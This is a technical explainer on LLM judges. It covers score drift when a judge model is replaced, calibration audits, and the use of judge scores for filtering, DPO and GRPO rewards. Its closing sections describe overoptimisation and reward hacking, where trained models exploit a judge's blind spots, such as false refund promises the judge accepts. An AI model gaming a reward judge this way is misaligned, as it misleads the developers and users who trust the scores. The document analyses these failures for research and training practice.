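Suppose 80% of the furniture shop's replies are good in both April and May. In April the judge passes 90% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones, so the pass rate is 78%. In May a new version of the judge passes 82% of the good replies and 20% of the bad ones, so the pass rate falls to about 70%. The chart shows a drop of about eight points, although the replies are as good as before and the new judge is slightly better at telling good from bad. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

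### How judges change

Many judges are hosted models, and the provider decides how long they stay available. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Preview models may get two weeks' notice. A judge that a developer has fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform becomes unavailable when its base model is shut down. The recommended replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is GPT-6 Luna. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Luna ranked models least accurately of the five judges that Han and Kim tested.

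A provider can also update a model without changing the name that developers use to call it, and developers edit their own prompts. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effects of a model change and a prompt edit, and found that the prompt edit shifted scores more. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work, and to choose the lower score when unsure between two, cut the average helpfulness score by 0.15. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the same instructions cut the overall score by 0.23.

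Developers also switch to cheaper judges, and the effect on accuracy depends on what is being judged. Yang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the small model was right 46% of the time and the large one 68%. On PandaLM, a broader set, they scored 78% and 77% respectively.

### Three failures and their remedies

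Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an output $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the output on each criterion, $w$ is the weight it gives each criterion, $b$ makes it harsher or more lenient overall, and $g$ converts the total into a mark. A new version can differ in any of the three. A different $b$ shifts the scale, a different $w$ can change the order of the outputs, and a flatter $g$ gives different outputs the same mark.

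Suppose the shop has five old replies, rated from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 6, and tries three possible new judges on them.

| Reply | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Passes | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, D | All |
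| Remedy | | Recalibrate | Rescore | Withhold |

With the shifted scale, the shop can recalibrate by adding a point to every new score or by lowering the pass mark to 5.

The changed order is harder to notice because the average and the pass rate stay the same, even though D now passes instead of C. No conversion formula can fix this in general, since two replies with the same old score may get different new ones, so the new judge has to score the old replies again.

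The judge that gives every reply a 7 raises the pass rate to 100%. Recalibration can't help because its scores don't vary, so the shop should hold the judge back, at least until a different prompt makes it distinguish between replies.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang looked for these failures in three real transitions. They used a fixed set of 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already identified their weaknesses. A calibration set of 48 contained 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The old and new versions of each judge scored the proposals with the same prompt and settings. Zhang and Yang registered the main analyses in advance.

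The table gives shifts and separations in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the difference between the average scores of the clean and flawed proposals, so higher is better.

| Transition | Shift in average | Tau, old with new | Top 30% replaced | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 0.51 | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
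| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

Developers often assume that newer judges are harsher. Two of these three became more lenient.

Qwen's change was mostly a shift in scale. A conversion fitted on 40 proposals typically removed about three quarters of the gap in the average. But even a straight-line conversion fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gaps for individual proposals. Recalibration can therefore correct a chart of monthly averages without making individual scores comparable.

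Gemma's average hardly moved because two large changes offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. The new ranking was probably an improvement, but scores from before and after the change can't be directly compared.

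Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. This is much stronger evidence that the new judge had stopped working than the 59% turnover in its top 30%, although that turnover is close to the 70% that random selection would produce. With so many ties, the top 30% depends largely on the tie-breaking rule, and a later comparison in the same paper implies a turnover of about 34%. Even the old version changed 38% of its own top 30% when it scored the pool a second time.

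The problem was in the final step, where the model turned its assessment into a score. Mistral 3.2 still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, its lists separated clean from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the range of scores. The same model spread its scores normally on 48 pieces of code, so testing a judge on one task is a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

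Zhang and Yang also checked whether a difference in subject knowledge explained the disagreement between the Qwen and Gemma versions. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a calibration set before it scores anything important. This takes about 200 calls, roughly what two judges need to score 48 items twice each. The developer asks three questions in order:

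1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the separation between good and bad items is below 0.30, withhold it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two judges agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
3. Has the scale shifted? If more than 10% of the pass-or-fail verdicts change, recalibrate.

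The audit was tested on two pairs of hosted models that had played no part in setting the thresholds. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 proposals and changed 12.5% of the verdicts, so the audit recommended recalibration. On 220 further proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the verdicts changed, so the audit had found a real problem but badly underestimated its size. Recalibrating with the original 48 proposals reduced the share of changed verdicts to 19%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its V4 Flash, and the audit again recommended recalibration, but nobody checked that result on a larger pool.

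The paper doesn't resolve a difficulty with the second question. The two Qwen versions agreed with each other at a tau of 0.61, less than each agreed with itself (0.70 and 0.68). The two GPT versions also agreed less with each other (0.85) than with themselves (0.89 and 0.92). Taken literally, the audit's rules call for rescoring in both cases, yet Zhang and Yang treat both as cases for recalibration. A developer who has the resources to rescore should probably do so even when the change looks like a simple shift.

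The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang formalised after seeing most of their data. The separation test is also unreliable near its limit. When they resampled the calibration set, the test flagged Mistral only 51% of the time, whereas the share of scores on one value flagged it clearly. For healthy judges, about 24 items were enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set, provided they included both clean and flawed ones. Nobody has yet tested the audit on a switch between model families, which tends to be more disruptive. Such switches replaced 40% to 77% of the top 30%.

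### Twelve judges marking the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, found larger shifts. Twelve judges each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how harsh a marker is, so a developer who chose a replacement judge by correlation alone could shift the record's average mark by as much as 219 points.

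All five changes of version or generation moved the average mark by more than chance could explain:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Updates changed not only a judge's harshness but also, in four of the five cases, its agreement with humans. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same. Agreement was measured by a weighted kappa, which is partly sensitive to harshness.

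Every judge was due to mark the same 12 check essays at the start of the study, partway through and at the end, at temperature zero, to catch any changes in the judge. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, and the judge's next 12 check requests all failed. Sunkavalli kept Sonnet 4's Portuguese marks but had no English ones from it. A refused request is obvious without check essays, so this episode doesn't show whether 12 essays would reveal an unannounced update.

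Sunkavalli's later simulations with the real marks are more informative. If both versions mark the same 20 essays, a paired test detects each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift takes about 100 essays. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline between the Sonnet versions to almost zero on average, with an error of up to 13 points either way in 95% of trials. Recalibration improved the marks for individual essays much less, and the typical error across all the judges fell only from 191 points to 160. Some of that remaining error may come from the human marks, which were taken from essay-correction websites, not a trained panel.

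### Telling a changed judge from a worse model

When live scores fall and nobody has announced an update, the developer needs to know whether to investigate the model or the judge. In Li's method, the current judge keeps rescoring a calibration set while it grades live replies. A change in the tuned model can't affect those stored items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

The difficulty is that the developer keeps checking. A significance test at the 5% level, repeated after each new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of Li's simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li replaces it with a running bet that the judge has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored item multiplies it by

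$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(\bar g - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $\bar g$ is its average at the start, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Reversing the sign inside the brackets gives a bet on a more lenient judge. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

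With 200 calibration items, and one rescored for every five live replies, Li's method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 replies. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 replies, it detected the switch in only four. After the change to the stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The monitored model had also got worse in half of those 120 runs, but the method doesn't report this once it has found a change in the judge, so the developer still has to check the model separately.

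### Fine-tuned judges and newer models

A developer can avoid withdrawals by fine-tuning an open-weight judge and keeping the weights, but the models it grades will still change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges work as those models change. The researchers sorted models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one, and sampled their answers to olympiad-style maths problems. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and a judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation. For each group of answers, the researchers trained three base models in three ways (SFT, DPO and both), which produced nine judges.

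All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Stale training may not be the only reason, because the same base models without judge training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer answers, which may simply be harder to judge. The benefit of retraining is clearer evidence that stale training matters, since judges trained on the newer answers beat the old judges on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On a second dataset, MMLU-Pro, the effects were in the same direction but smaller.

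Retrained judges mostly performed well on older outputs, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on older outputs. A retrained judge can therefore usually rescore the old outputs in a long record without much loss of accuracy.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. Adding new prompts to a test set may therefore make the judge less accurate.

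Singh and colleagues recommend continual training, in which the old judge learns from newer answers, as a balanced alternative to training from scratch. Their accuracy figures give limited support for this. On the newer answers, continual training raised the accuracy of the three DPO judges by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

### Replacing a judge

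A team replacing a judge has to do most of the work while the old model is still available. A team using GPT-4.1, for example, has until 14 January 2027 to run it alongside its replacement.

1. Pin the version. The developer calls a dated snapshot, not a name that always points to the latest release, and records the prompt, the rubric, the sampling settings and the code that extracts the score. A dated snapshot is still under the provider's control, so only a copy of the weights gives full protection.
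2. Store the raw outputs, meaning the tuned model's replies and the judge's complete responses. Yang and colleagues found that letting two judges debate raised accuracy by up to 32 points, but they had saved only the verdicts. Their software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.
3. Run both judges on the same calibration set, at least twice each. The items should come from the developer's own task and include clearly good and clearly bad ones. About 24 may reveal a broken judge, but 100 or more are safer for measuring a small shift. The human labels remain valid because they describe the replies, so the developer can use them to estimate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity.
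4. Keep the tuned model fixed during the switch. If both change in the same week, the new judge should also grade the old model's replies.
5. Rescore the history or start a new series. If the shop has stored 12 monthly sets of 400 replies, rescoring them takes 4,800 judgments. At the rates Lukassen and colleagues paid, that would cost between about $1.50 and $35.

If the old replies are gone, the team can join the two series of averages by recalibrating, provided the audit finds only a shift in scale between the judges. If it finds other differences, the team should start a new line on the chart, show both judges' scores for the month in which they overlapped, and compare later months only with one another.

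## Using judge scores to select training data and supply the reward

So far, the judge has mostly measured models. Its scores can also change a model, directly in four ways and indirectly in a fifth.

| Route | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering for SFT | Prompts, each with a finished reply | Keep the replies that pass | A smaller set of examples to imitate |
| Best-of-n | One prompt and n replies from the tuned model | Keep the reply with the highest score | One reply, for the user or for the SFT set |
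| Pairs for DPO | One prompt and two or more replies | Pair a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one | A preferred and a rejected reply |
| Reward in GRPO | One prompt and a group of new replies | Compare each score with the group's mean | An advantage for each reply, which sets the update |
| Grouping failures | Failed replies and the criteria they failed | Count the failures of each type | A list of data to collect next |

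Best-of-n can improve the replies that users receive, but it changes the model only if the developer trains on the selected replies.

### Filtering examples and forming pairs

Suppose the furniture shop uses its judge to filter 1,000 draft replies, half of them good. At the error rates measured earlier, the filter keeps 450 good replies and 150 bad ones, so the good share rises from 50% to 75%. A higher pass mark would remove more bad replies and also some good ones, which a shop with plenty of drafts can afford. But the last bad replies to go are the ones that look best to the judge, and the model learns to imitate whichever of them remain. (Drafts from a model related to the judge raise a further problem, which a later section covers.)

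NVIDIA used a judge to filter simulated customer-service conversations for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Language models generated the policies, tools and customers, then simulated 16 conversations for each scenario. The judge checked both the outcome and the steps that led to it. NVIDIA kept the successful conversations but dropped any scenario in which all 16 had succeeded or all 16 had failed. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in five domains for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano.

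Dropping scenarios in which all 16 attempts fail should remove impossible tasks only if the judge has a very low false-positive rate. If a judge passes 30% of bad conversations at random, the chance that it fails all 16 attempts at an impossible task is $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%. Nearly every impossible task would stay in the data, each with about five bad conversations marked as successes. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would let 15% of impossible tasks through. Requiring at least two successes per scenario would cut that share to about 1%.

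A judge can also add information to an automatic test. In software tasks, tests show whether the final code works but little about how the agent produced it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a judge with a rubric to help select agents' work for fine-tuning, and the resulting models did better on the test set. The judge had to be good at checking work but not an expert at the task.

For DPO, suppose the shop pairs a reply that passed with one that failed, on prompts where half of the model's replies are good. The passing reply is good 75% of the time, and the failing reply is bad 87.5% of the time. About 66% of the pairs are then correct, 3% are reversed, and in the other 31% both replies are good or both are bad. Those equal pairs teach the model only what influenced the judge, such as a neat layout. Keeping only pairs with a wide score gap should reduce the number of equal pairs.

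Preference pairs can have a large effect on judged quality, but later training can undo it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores after each stage of training for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat replies, the model scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO on pairs with deliberately high contrast. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered the score to 74.2, and about three times as much of this training returned it to 69.1. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval typically vary by about 1.2 points, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same two stages, the score on IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following, rose from 34.4 to 47.6 and then 68.1. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its AlpacaEval gain.

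### Grouping failures to decide what to collect

The shop can also use the failures the judge finds in live conversations to plan its next round of data collection. Suppose the judge fails 88 of 400 live replies, and the most common reason is that the reply didn't ask for a photo. The shop could then write new examples in which the assistant asks for one.

But if 80% of the live replies are good, about 32 of the 88 failures are good replies that the judge wrongly failed. These errors may cluster. For example, a judge that doesn't count "send us a picture" as a request for a photo would produce a large group of failures that better training data can't fix. Someone should therefore read a sample from each group before the shop collects more data.

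Developers can also use verdicts to choose among tasks they already have. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA measured how often the model passed each reinforcement-learning task, removed the tasks it always passed and moved gradually from easy tasks to hard ones. When progress stalled, NVIDIA measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and built a new sequence. A judge scored only some of these tasks, while others had tests or answer keys.

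### Three reward formulas

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict has to become a number. With a rubric, this is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that allows negative weights for faults:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

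where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Suppose the shop adds the fault "blames the customer", with a weight of −2, to its four criteria. A reply that forgets the photo but is otherwise perfect gets (4 + 3 + 1 + 2)/12, or 0.83. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, also allowed half marks, so the judge gave each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

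When the reward is a weighted share of the criteria met, a reply can make up for a serious fault by doing well on the other criteria. A reply that promises a refund the policy forbids but does everything else right gets 8/12, or 0.67. An empty reply gets 6/12, or 0.5, because it promises nothing and blames nobody. If the shop thinks a false promise is worse than silence, these rewards are in the wrong order. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) avoids this problem in training an agent to use software tools. The reward is normally the share of required criteria met, minus some penalties, but an agent that causes an unrequested side effect gets at most zero, and one that tries to inject instructions gets −0.25.

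For a judge that gives a single score, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the expected score over the judge's probabilities:

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $x$, on a scale from 0 to 9. Suppose the judge gives one reply a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, and another reply a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. Its most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.1 and 7.4. The developer needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

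A judge that compares replies can supply the average win rate within a group of $G$ samples:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of other replies that reply } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

If the judge ranks four replies consistently, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average reward in a group is one half by Liu and colleagues' formula, although they say it is always zero. The error doesn't affect training because GRPO subtracts the average from each reward.

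### How one point can set the update

In GRPO, a reply's advantage is its distance from the group's mean score, in standard deviations. Suppose the judge gives four replies 7, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are

$$\frac{7-7.25}{0.43} = -0.58 \text{ (three times)} \qquad \frac{8-7.25}{0.43} = +1.73$$

If all four replies deserved a 7 but the judge mistakenly gave one an 8, training makes that reply more likely and the other three less likely. Four scores of 7 would have produced no update.

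The size of the slip doesn't affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 10 give exactly the same advantages as a smaller slip would. Win rates have a similar drawback, since any consistent ranking of four replies gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the replies are almost equally good.

Grading errors are common in large groups. If a judge misgrades 5% of replies, 56% of groups with 16 equally good replies will contain at least one error. If the only error in such a group is a reply graded too high, that reply gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9. Random errors slow learning but tend to cancel over many prompts, while systematic errors, such as a bias towards length, don't cancel.

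One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the Nemotron 3.5 Super training did. The lone 8 then gets an advantage of 0.75, and the lone 10 gets 6.

Groups of replies with equal scores waste computing time, so some developers replace or discard them. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the training software drew new replies for such groups when a rubric supplied the reward. It didn't for the pass-or-fail control, because the experiment was meant to show how equal scores stall training. Any difference between the two runs therefore reflects the resampling as well as the rubric.

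When a judge supplies the scores, discarding groups whose replies all get the same score also selects for the judge's errors. Among groups of 16 equally good replies, this removes the 44% in which the judge graded every reply correctly and keeps the 56% in which it misgraded at least one.

### Ranking replies to the same prompt

Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO all depend on differences between replies to the same prompt. A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it detects these differences. Some prompts are so hard that every reply is poor, and others are so easy that every reply is good. If a judge's scores reflect only the difficulty of the prompt, they will correlate well with human scores across a whole dataset but can't identify the best of four replies to the same prompt.

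Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models and a reference score for each reply. GPT-5 graded the replies one at a time from 0 to 100. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices captured:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

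where each term is the average reference score of the chosen replies. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best reply.

Across all replies, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

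Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Given these shares, only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation comes from the judge distinguishing between replies to the same prompt.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs. If quality and scores followed normal distributions with no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%.

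Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A good judge can therefore be quite useful for selection, but its overall correlation always overstates how good it is. Easy cases add to the overstatement. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, though it was no better at choosing between similar replies. A developer should test a training judge on several replies from the model it will train.

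The test closest to GRPO was a pilot in which one Llama model wrote all four replies to each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

Calibration can't solve the problem, because a conversion that always maps a higher score to a higher score leaves the order of the replies unchanged. Landesberg tried such a conversion on the five judges. It raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

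These results concern a single choice between finished replies, and Landesberg didn't train any models. Weak ranking within prompts should also make GRPO training slower and noisier, but Landesberg didn't measure by how much. The reference scores are themselves a stand-in for true quality.

### Scoring singly or in pairs

Landesberg also had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies and compared its preferences with its earlier single scores. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in this best-of-2 test rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply. The 3,662 pairs with equal single scores but different reference scores give a fairer measure. When GPT-5 compared those replies directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choice was right 78.5% of the time.

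Pairwise comparison lost its advantage in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% from single scores and 12.3% from pairs on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. Comparing pairs also used 2.4 and 2.1 times as many tokens, respectively. GPT-5 had recovered only 21% from single scores in the main test, so the absolute figures deserve little trust. Even so, pairs aren't automatically better, and a developer should try both methods on the actual task.

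The cost depends on the method and the size of the group:

| Method | Judge calls, 8 replies | Judge calls, 16 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Score each reply | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each reply with the next, in a circle | 8 | 16 |
| Compare all pairs once | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 56 | 240 |

Liu and colleagues found that, with groups of eight replies, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with single scores. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA arranged the replies in a circle and compared each one with its two neighbours. The judge sees each reply first in one comparison and second in the other, which reduces order bias, but a reply's reward depends partly on which neighbours it gets.

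Another way to break ties is to score each reply several times and average the results. In a trial by Landesberg on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per reply raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% but took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. In a simulation, rescoring only the top two replies when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

### What model developers report

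*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives an unusually detailed recipe. NVIDIA first trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as the judge, using human preference data. The judge gave each reply in a pair a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranked the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A reply's reward was the average of its scores from two comparisons. If both replies in a comparison had the same helpfulness score, the ranking $s_r$ broke the tie:

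$$s_1 \leftarrow s_1 + (3.5 - s_r) \qquad s_2 \leftarrow s_2 + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If two replies both score 4 and have a ranking of 2, this rule changes their scores to 5.5 and 2.5. It can turn a tie into a three-point gap, while replies that score 4 and 3 would be only one point apart.

The judge saw only the final answers, and the model's reasoning before those answers grew rapidly during training. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for brevity within each group of replies. The shortest reasoning received half a point more than the longest, and the shortest answer likewise received half a point more than the longest. The shortest reply also received a separate bonus if its quality was near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy.

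*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a similar judge but compared every pair of replies to a prompt. Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 replies each, which required 15,360 comparisons. At the rates Lukassen and colleagues paid, one step would cost about $5 to $112. After 160 steps of training with this reward, the model's score on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark rose from 71.5 to 80.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 on creative writing. Most of the gain came in the first 100 steps, by which point the hard-prompt score had reached 81.7.

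These are large gains, but judge models also score Arena-Hard v2. The results are good evidence that a second judge liked the changes and weaker evidence that people would. (A later section covers what happens when training on such rewards continues for much longer.)

The same report describes a faster method, in which the model learned to match the word-by-word probabilities of three specialised checkpoints. The model reached 85.5 on hard prompts and 71.0 on creative writing in 52 steps. One of those checkpoints had been trained with the judge's reward, so the method still depended on the judge.

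Developers also limit where the judge's reward applies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA excluded maths and competitive programming from the stage that used this reward because answer checkers and tests are more reliable there. In an early experiment that included maths prompts, performance on the AIME 2025 maths competition fell by 2%. Unfamiliar prompts could destabilise training or even make it collapse, though larger reward models handled unfamiliar replies better.

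Some developers freeze the judge before training the model, and others train the two together. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee trained a judge on a fixed set of preferences and then froze it. Where a reference answer was available, a reply received a reward of 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being tuned graded its own outputs using rubrics on tasks without a simple check, and reinforcement learning improved its judging and its answers together. DeepSeek says this gave robust scoring with few human annotations, but it doesn't report the gain from this approach separately. Because the judge changes during such a run, a rising reward could mean better answers, a more lenient judge or both.

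## Why training against a judge raises its score without raising quality

Every judge accepts some bad outputs, and optimisation makes whatever the judge accepts more common, whether it is good or not.

Suppose half of 1,000 replies from the furniture shop's model are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones. Ten of the 500 bad replies falsely tell the customer that the refund is already on its way, and the judge accepts all ten. It also accepts 140 of the other 490 bad replies, so its overall false-positive rate is the usual 30%. The shop trains the model on the accepted replies until it writes each kind of reply in the same proportions as the accepted set, then has it write another batch and repeats the process.

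| Rounds of training | Replies the judge accepts | Good replies | False promises of a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 75% | 2% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 3% |
| 20 | 91% | 86% | 14% |
| 30 | 93% | 68% | 32% |
| 50 | 98% | 20% | 80% |

For the first five rounds, the judge's score and true quality rise together because training removes ordinary bad replies. After that, hardly any of those are left. The judge still rejects one good reply in ten but none of the false promises, so false promises make up a larger share of the replies each round. This is overoptimisation, in which the training judge's score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

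Training can make a mistake more common only if the model sometimes makes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two rates before training began. The product was a better predictor of which mistake a model would exploit first than the judge's false-positive rate alone. The models exploited the judge only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted reply is often the only accepted one in its GRPO group and so gets a large advantage.

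A judge's mistakes also have to form a pattern to affect new prompts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

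A consistent error spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When asked new questions, the Llama model trained on the judge's verdicts refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. The model still knew most of them, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". A judge's false rejections can do as much damage as its false acceptances.

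### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern in language models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference judge and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the training judges. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each training judge, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

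They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

This is the average, over the optimised model's replies, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

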